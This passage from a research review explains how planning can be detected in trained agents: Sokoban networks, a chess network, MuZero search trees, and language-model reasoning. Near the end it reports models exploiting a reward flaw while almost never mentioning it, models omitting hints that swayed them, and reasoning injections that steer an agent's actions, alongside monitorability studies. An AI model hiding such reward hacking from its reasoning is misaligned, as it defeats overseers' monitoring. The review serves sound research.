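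Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps in 1,000 games, giving the network 15 extra ticks of computation, and the probes' predictions became more accurate over those ticks. They also examined copies of the network saved during training. The copies that gained most from thinking time tended to be those for which the probes' predictions were most accurate.

### Changing the plan inside the network

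To test whether the network uses this information to choose its moves, Bush and colleagues tried to change the plan. They designed 25 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route to a target. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 levels of each type.

Left alone, the agent took the short route. To redirect it, the researchers added a probe's weights to the network's activity at selected squares:

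$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random weights |
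|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights sometimes worked well on the agent's route. At the last layer, their success rate had a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points across five attempts, so at least one set must have succeeded often. The trained probes were much more consistent, and they did far better than random weights on boxes at the last layer. This is strong evidence that the arrows help control behaviour. However, the levels were simple, and the researchers had to repeat the "never" edit at every step.

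Results were weaker on harder levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used similar probes on difficult levels from the standard collection. Editing a box's arrow produced the intended change in 49.3% of cases, compared with only 7.1% for the agent's arrow. Some edits seem to have failed because they required pushing a box where it would get stuck. Counting an attempt as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without trapping a box raised the figures to 82.5% and 20.7%.

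When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan and followed it. An agent that replans as it goes would do the same, although this behavior makes the plan harder to control from outside.

The probes also helped to explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the arrows improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments in other games. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The circling therefore seems to give the network time to improve its plan before it makes a push that it can't undo. Someone watching the agent without access to the network could mistake the circling for aimless wandering.

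### How the network builds its plan

Probes can show what a plan contains without showing how the network produced it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a DRC network with 1.29 million parameters. They inspected all 96 channels of its memory by eye and found that many, which they call *path channels*, stand for movement in a particular direction. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel at some square means that the agent will push a box right from that square if one is there.

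The network forms a plan through several processes, which overlap in time:

1. Weights that respond to the picture start short paths next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Other weights extend the paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels. These stop a path from growing and can spread back along it, erasing the part that leads to the obstacle.
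4. Where two directions compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the other.
5. The network copies the box paths into channels for the agent's own movements, picks out the next move and passes it to the output.

Suppose a row has a box on square 2 and a target on square 6. The agent has to push the box right from squares 2, 3, 4 and 5. In an idealised version of the mechanism, "right" first becomes active on square 2, where the box is, and on square 5, next to the target. A push from square 2 moves the box to square 3, so the forward path extends to square 3. The box can reach square 5 if the agent pushes it right from square 4, so the backward path extends to square 4 and joins the forward path.

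The weights that extend the paths encode where a box ends up after a push. So the network learned part of a model of the game, although nobody gave it a model or trained it to build one.

A 20-by-20 level shows how the network abandons a bad route. A path growing backwards from the target reached a junction and went straight on, because the weights for continuing in a line are larger than those for turning. It then hit a wall. Negative numbers spread back from the wall until the path took the other branch, which led to a solution. When the researchers forced the numbers near the wall to be positive, the bad path survived, and the network planned a route through the wall.

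The researchers tested the competition between directions in a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route became slightly stronger and the other disappeared. After they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover moves between 10 and 50 steps away. This lets the network store two plans for the same square, such as pushing one box down from it soon and another box right from it later.

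### Testing the labels

Taufeeque and colleagues classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels. Of the other 37, eight held the agent's next move, eight mainly marked targets and other objects, and 21 had no pattern the researchers could identify. They tested these labels because a person looking through 96 channels can easily see patterns that don't matter to the network.

In one test, researchers stopped groups of channels from carrying information over from earlier steps, so those channels could hold only what the network calculated from the latest picture. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Disrupting more channels could by itself do more damage, so the researchers also tried 37 path channels chosen at random, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. The path channels matter more, but the others also contribute.

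In another test, the researchers edited channels to make the agent take a different action. An attempt succeeded if they could produce any of the alternative actions, so the comparison uses the more generous scores for the probes from 2024:

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels that feed the output | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
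| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Box arrows, using probes | 82.5% |
| Agent arrows, using probes | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are weak evidence of planning because those channels hold only the next move, so editing them is much like choosing the move directly. The scores for the path channels are more informative. Direct editing worked only slightly better than using probes for the box channels, but much better for the agent channels. The researchers suggest that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. They say the agent channels scored lower because these channels control the next move only when the agent is not pushing a box.

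Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers repair a failure. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, counting the outer walls, and it could not solve one 40-by-40 level because its paths faded after 10 to 15 squares. The researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the paths by a constant, without further training. The paths then stretched far enough for the agent to solve the level. The main text of their paper gives the constant as 1.4, but the detailed account gives 1.2 and reports that 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop.

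They also had to replace the network's output layer, which accepts only boards of the original size, with a small probe that reads the next move. This repair is still much more direct than collecting new examples and retraining. But finding it took a detailed understanding of the network, whereas a technician can correct a planner's record of a door without knowing how the planner searches.

### Why the network prefers one route

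Someone who can read the path channels can tell where the agent is going to push each box and why it is walking to the far side of one. It's harder to say why the network chose one route over another. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes, so a natural explanation would be that it chose the route because it is shorter.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by placing two unfinished paths in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. Each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer path. When the researchers changed the starting point so that the longer path needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network chose the shorter path.

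The network therefore favours the path that connects first, and the strength of the connection can break a tie. Short paths normally connect first because all paths grow at about the same speed. So the explanation "it took this route because it is shorter" predicts the agent's behaviour well but does not describe how the network compares routes. The same explanation would also misdescribe a planner that returns the first plan it finds, but an engineer can discover that by reading the planner's code.

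This also bears on whether the network performs a *search*, meaning that it generates several plans, predicts how good each would be and chooses the best. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that it does not, after looking for a stored value for each plan and not finding one. The later work found something in between. Partial paths compete, and obstacles count against them, but a path's strength does not reflect the cost of its steps.

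Based on the later results, the researchers call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The term seems reasonable if it only requires growing and pruning paths towards targets, but the evidence is weaker if it requires comparing the expected results of complete plans.

### How far the Sokoban result extends

Sokoban and DRC are unusually well suited to this kind of study. The game takes place on a grid, each push affects only neighbouring squares, and the network's memory has a place for every square, so researchers knew where to look for a plan. A plan such as "make armour, then enter the dungeon" has no natural position on a grid, so it is much less obvious where a network would store it.

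Probes also depend on someone guessing the right concepts. The 2024 study included probes for the next box the agent would move and the next target it would fill. Editing the network with these probes worked in only about 15% of cases for boxes and 13% for targets, even on the more generous measure. If researchers had tried only those two concepts, they might have concluded that the network had no significant plan. Inspecting channels directly avoids choosing concepts in advance, but a person still has to recognise a pattern, and nobody recognised one in 21 of the channels.

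The 2025 study found path channels, path extension and competition between directions in four more DRC networks trained with different random seeds. This is reassuring because, in the experiments on colour and shape, different seeds produced agents with different goals.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found a readable plan in a ResNet, a network without memory that builds its plan from scratch at every step as information passes through its layers. They did not test whether editing that plan changes the network's moves. In the slides for their paper, Bush and colleagues describe their evidence of planning in a ResNet as preliminary. They also report signs that a DRC agent plans in a simplified Pac-Man game, searching only forwards. In the paper, they say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

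Even the best-understood DRC network has unexplained behaviour. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and the 2025 study does not explain what determines when it switches. Moving the agent's starting position by one square can also change which plan it chooses, for no apparent reason.

An agent can also head for a goal without researchers finding a list of steps inside it. In the maze-solving network that Mini and colleagues studied, the channels that track the cheese influence where the mouse goes, much as the path channels influence the agent in Sokoban. Because the cheese channels represent a possible destination but not the moves for getting there, studying them helps researchers identify what the mouse is heading for. It remains unclear whether the network has worked out a route.

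### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger network, the 109-million-parameter policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally combines this network with a tree search, but the researchers used the network alone, so any look-ahead had to take place inside it.

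The network learned by imitating the results of tree searches run by an earlier version, so it is not a clean example of learning without a model. It does show that a network can learn some look-ahead in training and use it without an external search.

The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. Each puzzle has a single best line of play, which is at least three moves long. Move 1 is the player's, move 2 is the opponent's reply, and move 3 is the player's next move.

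If the network looks ahead, the square where move 3 lands should affect its choice of move 1. Jenner and colleagues tested this by replacing the network's activity at one square with its activity from a slightly altered board. Doing this to move 3's landing square at the tenth layer had an effect equivalent, on average, to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Most other squares mattered far less, and even the most influential of these had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

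They also found a component that passes information from the landing square of move 3 back to that of move 1. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, removing that single connection had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. A probe predicted move 3's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights.

These results cover only a single line of play in difficult positions that the network gets right. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to moves 5 and 7 and found weaker signs of look-ahead at move 7. Cruz also found evidence that the network considers alternative lines, since disrupting the squares in one line often led the network to choose the other. The results varied greatly with the type of position, so they do not establish that the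 network looks ahead before every move.

### When the network overrides its own look-ahead

A network can also work out a good line of play and then choose something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found this in the same chess network. They passed the activity at each layer directly to the output, which showed the move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. They collected 8,648 *forgotten puzzles*, in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final layer did not.

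Look-ahead seemed to work much as usual in these unsolved puzzles. The landing square of move 3 still had an outsized influence, and a probe could predict that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But the network didn't play the first move of the line. In 87.3% of the puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network made a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers favour safe play, which is usually sensible but wrong in these positions. They altered the activity just before the last layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

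This supports their explanation, but the same change also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in a general test set that no layer had solved before. Part of the improvement may therefore come from making the network more aggressive rather than from releasing a solution it had already found. On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

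Forgotten puzzles are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a network's internal plan to explain its moves. Suppose a program decoded the chess network's future moves and displayed them to a spectator. In a forgotten puzzle, the program could show a winning line that begins with a sacrifice while the network played a quiet move elsewhere on the board. The network would have computed the displayed line, but that line would not explain the move it played.

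## If an agent plans with a learned model, does its search explain the move?

Leela Chess Zero normally combines its network with a tree search. A search leaves a record of the moves it tried and how promising each looked, which people can read much more easily than a network's internal activity. When the search uses the real rules of chess, every node in its tree is a position that someone could set up on a board.

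*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind program that searches using a model of the game it has learned, without being given the rules. It matched AlphaZero, a superhuman program that had the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. MuZero's search chooses its moves, so the search tree faithfully records part of each decision. But neural networks produce the numbers in the tree, and its nodes need not resemble anything in the game.

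### How MuZero builds its tree

MuZero has three parts, all of them neural networks:

- The *representation function* turns recent observations, such as the last few screens of a game, into a set of numbers called a *hidden state*.
- The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the expected reward and the next hidden state.
- The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and outputs a value and a probability for each action. These probabilities are called the *prior*, because they are the network's preferences before any search.

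The program then runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree by repeating three steps. Each repetition is called a simulation.

1. Start from the present and follow the action with the highest score at each node, until the path reaches an action that the search has not tried there.
2. Add a node for that action, using the dynamics function to produce its hidden state and the prediction function to estimate its value and prior.
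3. Go back along the path, add one to the visit count of each action on it, and include the new estimate in each action's average value.

The score of action a in hidden state s is

$$Q(s,a) + c(n)\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+N(s,a)}, \qquad c(n) = c_1 + \log\frac{n+c_2+1}{c_2}$$

Q is the action's average value so far, rescaled to between 0 and 1. P is the prior, N is the number of times the search has tried the action in that state, and n is the sum of N over all the actions there. Schrittwieser and colleagues set c₁ to 1.25 and c₂ to 19,652, so c(n) stays close to 1.25 unless the search is very long. The term added to Q is a bonus that is larger for actions with a higher prior and shrinks as the search tries them.

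After 800 simulations in board games or 50 in Atari, MuZero chooses its real action according to the visit counts. The probability of each action is proportional to its visit count N raised to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called the *temperature*. With T at 1, an action with 70% of the visits has a 70% chance of being chosen. Lower temperatures favour the most visited action more strongly.

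Suppose the delivery robot used MuZero, and door A was locked throughout its training. Its prior gives 0.93 to corridor B, 0.069 to fetching the key and 0.001 to corridor A. This morning a caretaker unlocked the door. The first 49 simulations have all begun with B and found an average value of 0.8:

| First action | Average value | Prior | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take B | 0.8 | 0.93 | 49 | 0.96 |
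| Fetch key | 0 (untried) | 0.069 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Take A | 0 (untried) | 0.001 | 0 | 0.01 |

The 50th simulation also begins with B, and the robot takes B. The bonus for A grows so slowly that the search would not try A for tens of thousands of simulations. This example leaves out the random noise that MuZero can add to the prior for the first action.

This tree shows that the search never considered A. A classical planner's tree also has no branch for A when the door is locked, but there the reader can look up the precondition that failed. Here the branch is missing because a policy network gave A a low prior, so explaining why A was left out means interpreting that network, the kind of system that was hard to interpret in the first place.

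### What the model is allowed to leave out

MuZero's training compares its forecasts with the next five steps of recorded play. The forecasts cover only the reward, the value, and the action probabilities that the search produced at each step. A hidden state doesn't have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the agent as free to invent whatever rules for the game help it plan most accurately.

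The theory behind this is *value equivalence*, which Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define using the *Bellman update*. For a policy π and a function v that gives every state a value, the update at state s is the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big]$$

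A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if it gives the same updates as the environment for all of them, even if it gets everything else wrong.

In the chain of two decisions, going up leads to s₁ and going down leads to s₂, and both states are worth 2 to an agent that plays well. A model that swapped the two destinations would still give the starting state a value of 2, so it is value equivalent for the best policy and its values, although it is wrong about where each move leads. The mistake shows up when the model is also tested on a policy that always goes up. Under that policy, s₁ is worth 2 and s₂ is worth 1, so the swapped model gives the start a value of 1 instead of 2. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as the policies and functions become more varied, until only the true model remains.

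MuZero's training is a little stricter than the first test. The best next move is up in s₁ and down in s₂, so a model that had to predict the search's choices would have to tell the two states apart. But it could still ignore anything that doesn't affect rewards, values or choices, such as the colour of a corridor's walls. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents this as an advantage, since learning a conventional model may waste effort on irrelevant detail. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model can be good for making decisions even if it reproduces pixels poorly, and a visually accurate one can lead to poor decisions if it misses what matters for reward.

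A hidden state may also contain more than a description of the world. MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero with less computation per node. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that each use of the dynamics function may add to the program's analysis of the position. If so, some of that analysis happens inside the nodes and isn't visible in the search tree.

### Turning hidden states back into pictures

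One remedy is to train another network, a *decoder*, to turn each hidden state into a picture of the game. Some agents already have a decoder. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) contrasts MuZero with Dreamer, whose model learns to reconstruct its observations. But Dreamer uses its predicted futures to train a policy and does not search before each move.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added a decoder to MuZero and trained it on five games. The decoder learned alongside the other parts, so it could affect how the agent played. It had little overall cost:

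| Game | Score with decoder | Score without |
|---|---|---|
| Go, 9-by-9 board (Elo rating) | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (Elo rating) | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 |

Each result comes from a single training run, so the differences in either direction may be due to chance. In Breakout, scores ranged from 331 to 384 across different decoder settings, with no clear trend.

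In the board games, the decoded pictures showed the stones accurately for the present position and several moves ahead, but were blurry by about 20 moves. The Atari pictures were worse from the start, with a missing ball in Breakout and smudged ghosts in Ms. Pacman. The forecasts stayed close to the real game for five steps, the furthest ahead the model was trained to predict, and then deteriorated badly.

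If the ball is missing from a decoded picture, the hidden state may not contain its position, or may contain it in a form that the decoder did not learn to draw. The Breakout pictures were mostly wrong until the researchers gave the decoder's errors a large weight in training. A clear picture shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not whether the search relies on it.

The decoder is most useful for looking inside a search. Guei and colleagues decoded a tree from Gomoku, in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. Nodes for legal positions produced clear images, while those showing illegal moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point, produced blurry ones. MuZero checks legality against the real game only for the first move in the tree. After that, it relies on having learned that some moves never happen.

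The tree also continued after the game had ended. On one branch, Black won and White then completed a row of five as well. The value still favoured Black after White's extra move, but a person reading the branch might think the program had planned for that move or missed Black's win. Across 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about 10 steps past the end. So the search was using accurate values on a branch that could not occur in a real game.

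Search can also cancel out errors in the values by averaging them. In Go, some estimates were too high and others too low, so their average was more accurate than a typical single estimate. This helps MuZero play well with an imperfect model, so a good move is weak evidence that any particular branch was right. The correction has limits, since searches of thousands of simulations made play worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, though they still helped in Go and Gomoku.

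### Where the values can be trusted

A search tree would explain a choice well if it contained accurate values for the action taken and the alternatives. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested the accuracy of MuZero's model by training 30 agents on the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on Breakout. It compared the rewards each model predicted with the rewards the same actions earned in the real game.

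For the agents' own policies, the models' predictions were almost perfect a step or so ahead, but the errors grew steadily as the predictions extended to 10 steps, or five in Breakout. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policies that had collected their training data.

The researchers next tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two games. The model made larger errors on sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. Models saved early in training also gave inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same agents learned later. This was clear in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but less so in Breakout, perhaps because the forecasts there were so short. An agent planning with such a model could consider a better way of playing without rating it as better.

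To find out what this does to a search, the researchers replaced the prior with equal probabilities for all actions. They also replaced the value estimates at the ends of branches with random play inside the model, so that the result would depend on the model itself. This search worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It did much better with the prior restored. In Cart Pole, the researchers confirmed that the prior kept the search closer to the agent's usual actions, where the model made smaller errors. The prior therefore saves time by directing the search to promising actions, and it also steers the search away from places where the model is inaccurate.

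Errors in the value network also seem to mislead the search. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, gave trained MuZero agents a search that ignored the prior and tried every action in turn. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the real game instead of the learned model. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one once and pick the one with the highest value. This did substantially worse than following the prior with no search. Like the model, the value network seems to make its largest mistakes about actions the agent rarely takes.

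This is a serious problem for contrastive questions. If someone asks the robot "why not A?", a program could force the search to explore A and report the value it finds. But the robot almost never took A in training, so that value is the least trustworthy. With a hand-written planning model, an untried action is as easy to evaluate as any other.

Researchers are already building explanation tools that extend a tree in this way. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, note that most people find raw visit counts and values difficult to interpret. In their system, a language model answers questions from the search record, and if the tree lacks evidence about the action in question, the program expands it first. Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*,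 propose drawing extra data for explanations from common improvements to the search algorithm, which requires no knowledge of the specific game. Both approaches can make a tree much easier to read. But if they were applied to MuZero, the added branches would be only as accurate as its learned model, and a fluent explanation could hide the difference between a well-tested value and a guess.

### How much the search contributes

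Hamrick and colleagues measured what the search adds when an agent is playing, as opposed to learning. They trained MuZero agents with search on eight tasks, then had them act on the prior alone. In this table, 0 is the score of an untrained agent and 100 is the score of the full MuZero, which searches before every move:

| Task | Score without search when playing |
|---|---|
| Hero (Atari) | 100.3 |
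| Minipacman | 96.8 |
| Cheetah | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 87.7 |
| Go, 9-by-9 board | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | 32.6 |

The median was 90.3. Search mattered far more during training. Agents that looked only one step ahead when learning and always acted on the prior had a median score of 46.7. So the search that most influenced a move may have happened long before the game began, and the tree built to choose that move doesn't include it.

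Schrittwieser and colleagues had seen something similar in Atari, where MuZero played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following its policy network. They suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. But in Go, MuZero played better with more search time, up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training.

He et al. got a different result. In all three of their games, agents that searched did substantially better throughout training than the same agents acting on the prior alone. Several differences between the studies may explain why their results differ.

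The most obvious difference is the amount of training. Search has less to add once the policy network is nearly as good as it can be, and He and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the earlier result. Hamrick and colleagues reported scores from the last tenth of training, which on Cheetah, Humanoid and Acrobot lasted 5 million steps of 1,024 examples each. In the other study, the researchers trained the Lunar Lander agents for 1 million steps of 64 examples each and followed them from the beginning.

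The way the agents picked actions may also have favoured search. In Lunar Lander the temperature was 0.35, so with two actions, the searching agent would choose one that had 70% of the visits about 92% of the time. The prior learns to copy the visit shares, so an agent sampling from it would choose that action only about 70% of the time. Part of the searching agent's lead could therefore come from taking its most-visited action more consistently. Hamrick and colleagues say that in their version the prior learned from probabilities that already included the temperature, which would have narrowed this gap. The temperature also cannot explain the result in Breakout, where it stayed at 1.

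The value network may be the reason search beat the prior in Breakout. He et al. note that their comparison does not separate the value network's contribution from the model's. When they replaced the network's estimates with random play, searching with the learned model no longer beat the prior in Breakout, though it still did in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander.

The tasks also differed, and a median hides the extremes. Hamrick and colleagues' Go agent won 40% of its games against a strong amateur program without search and 72% with it. Search looks essential if only Go and Acrobot are considered. Neither team ran the experiment that would separate these causes, but the results are compatible, because search adds little when a well-trained network already picks good actions and more when it doesn't.

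The search tree therefore explains some moves better than others. MuZero always chooses its move from the visit counts, so the tree is part of the cause even when the network alone would have chosen the same move. The same is true of the plan in the delivery robot that followed its plan and kept a network as a backup. But the tree adds little to the explanation when the search only confirms the prior, and it adds the most when the two disagree. Comparing the prior with the final visit counts is easy, and it would show whether the search changed the agent's preference and which branches led to the change.

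### A graph made of remembered images

The nodes of a learned plan can also be things that people recognise. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) combined reinforcement learning with an ordinary route planner to guide an agent through simulated houses. The agent sees an image of its surroundings and an image of its goal, and moves north, south, east or west.

First, the agent learns a policy for reaching nearby goals with a model-free method. It gets −1 for every step until it arrives, so the value of a goal is minus the number of steps needed to reach it. Reversing the sign turns the value network into an estimate of distance. The program then plans as follows:

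1. It takes images that the agent has already seen from the *replay buffer*, a store of past experience. Each image is a node.
2. It estimates the distance from each image to every other, and adds an edge wherever the estimate is below a limit.
3. It adds the current image and the goal image, and finds the shortest path between them with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for graphs.
4. The policy heads for the first image on the path, called a *waypoint*, and the program plans again as the agent moves.

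In a familiar house, the agent reached about 90% of goals up to 20 steps away, while the success of four earlier methods fell quickly with distance. Eysenbach and colleagues also trained agents on 100 houses and tested them in 22 new ones, after collecting 1,000 random images in each new house to build the graph. The agents reached almost 80% of goals 10 steps away and 40% of goals 20 steps away. Without the graph, they reached below 20% at 10 steps and close to zero at 20. Removing the plan therefore lowered performance far more than it did in most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks, which is good evidence that the waypoints guide the agent.

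A person could follow such a plan by looking through the images in order, but only part of the system is open to inspection:

| Part | What a person can inspect | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | The remembered images | Whether the network can tell two similar rooms apart |
| Edges | The estimated distances | Why an estimate is 3 steps and not 30 |
| Route | The waypoints, and how the algorithm chose them | Nothing further, given the distances |
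| Movement | The waypoint the agent is heading for | Why the policy turns left on the way there |

The most dangerous errors are in the edges. If the network wrongly judges two distant places to be close, the shortest path will probably run through the false link, because it looks like a shortcut. Eysenbach and colleagues call such a link a "wormhole". They reduced the problem by combining several networks' estimates, which raised the success rate by 10 to 20% for goals at least 10 steps away. A person might also spot a wormhole in the plan, which would show, for example, a kitchen right before a bedroom at the other end of the house. Deleting that edge and planning again would be much simpler than retraining the network, but it would not correct the network's other estimates.

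If the graph contains no path to the goal, the agent uses the policy alone, without a plan, so there are no waypoints to read.

A missing edge is harder to interpret than a false one. The network puts all distances beyond a certain length into one category, so an unreachable place and a very distant one can look the same. Suppose the delivery robot had a graph like this, with photographs from both sides of door A but no edge between them. Someone studying the graph would see the gap and understand why the route goes through corridor B. But the graph would not record whether the door was locked, the way round was too long, or the network had misjudged the distance.

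## Do the plans that language-model agents write explain their actions?

A graph of remembered images shows people where an agent is heading, but they have to work out the reasons themselves. Agents built on language models write their reasons down. If one drove the delivery robot, it might write "Door A is locked and fetching the key takes longer, so I will use B" and then take corridor B. No planner compared the routes. The same neural network wrote the sentence and chose the corridor, although the sentence looks like an answer a planner could give.

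### A policy that writes plans

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. This makes it a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of human writing. Many then turn it into a *reasoning model*, which writes out its working before it answers. They commonly do this by training it on long worked examples and then using reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes.

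The last stage of training is usually model-free. Like PPO, it raises the probability of choices that led to high rewards. But these agents are not purely model-free learners, because they have already learned a great deal about doors and keys from human writing.

The reward usually depends on the result, not on the written reasoning (the *chain of thought*). Two networks that write the same text and give the same answers earn the same reward, even if only one uses the text to reach its answers.

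Developers turn a language model into an agent by adding a program that carries out the model's choices, such as running a command or driving to a corridor. In a common design called ReAct, the model writes a thought, chooses an action and receives an observation. *Mathematical Framing for Different Agent Strategies* (2025) describes how the program then adds the thought and the observation to the text that the model reads before its next step. A plan written at the start therefore stays in the input for every later action unless the program removes it.

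This gives the plan a route by which it can affect what the agent does. If s is the text so far and t is the plan the agent writes next, the probability of action a is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_t P(t \mid s)\, P(a \mid s, t)$$

Suppose the robot writes "take B" on 93% of trips and "fetch the key" on the rest. It will take B 93% of the time whether it always follows the plan it wrote or ignores the plan and takes B with probability 0.93 on every trip. The plan affects the action only if P(a | s, t) changes with t, and we can test this by editing the plan, as with the plan on the robot's screen.

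A written plan can also leave out some of the reasoning. The network calculates with thousands of numbers to produce each token, but only the chosen token appears in the text. The original request and all the observations are still in its input, so it can get from "door A is locked" to "take B" without using the plan. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates *legibility*, whether a person can follow the text, from *coverage*, whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed. It treats faithfulness as a further question. "B is the best route" is legible, but it leaves out the locked door, and it is unfaithful if the network takes B only because B is its usual choice.

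### Hints that models used and did not mention

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models' chains of thought leave out an influence that the researchers had planted. The researchers gave a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

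With more reinforcement learning, the rate rose at first but soon levelled off. In another test, the researchers trained models on tasks with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but on most of the tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

These results show that a chain of thought can omit a decisive cause, but not that the rest of the text had no effect. A model can also answer many multiple-choice questions with little working, so it needed the text less than it would in a long task. *Monitoring Monitorability* later used many kinds of test, including some that change the input as the hints do, and found frontier models "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable". A model is *monitorable* to the extent that someone can detect particular things about its behaviour, such as cheating, here by reading its reasoning. Longer chains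 of thought were typically easier to monitor.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Language models can also plan without writing the plan down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. When the first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model ended the second with "rabbit". A model that considered only the next word would start the second line without having chosen a rhyme, and choose one only when it reached the end.

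The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit", and when they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green". The intended ending therefore shaped the words leading up to it, much as the path channels shaped the Sokoban agent's moves.

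This plan covers one line of verse, so it is weak evidence that an agent could carry out a day's work by following a plan that appears nowhere in its text. But it does show that such a model does some planning outside the text it writes.

### Replacing the reasoning

In several newer experiments, researchers replaced an agent's reasoning and observed its next action. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) used 400 pairs of actions from ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds, moves and heats household objects. For each pair, the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action. The original model then chose the worse action 81.75% of the time, compared with 28.25% after it was trained to evaluate actions.

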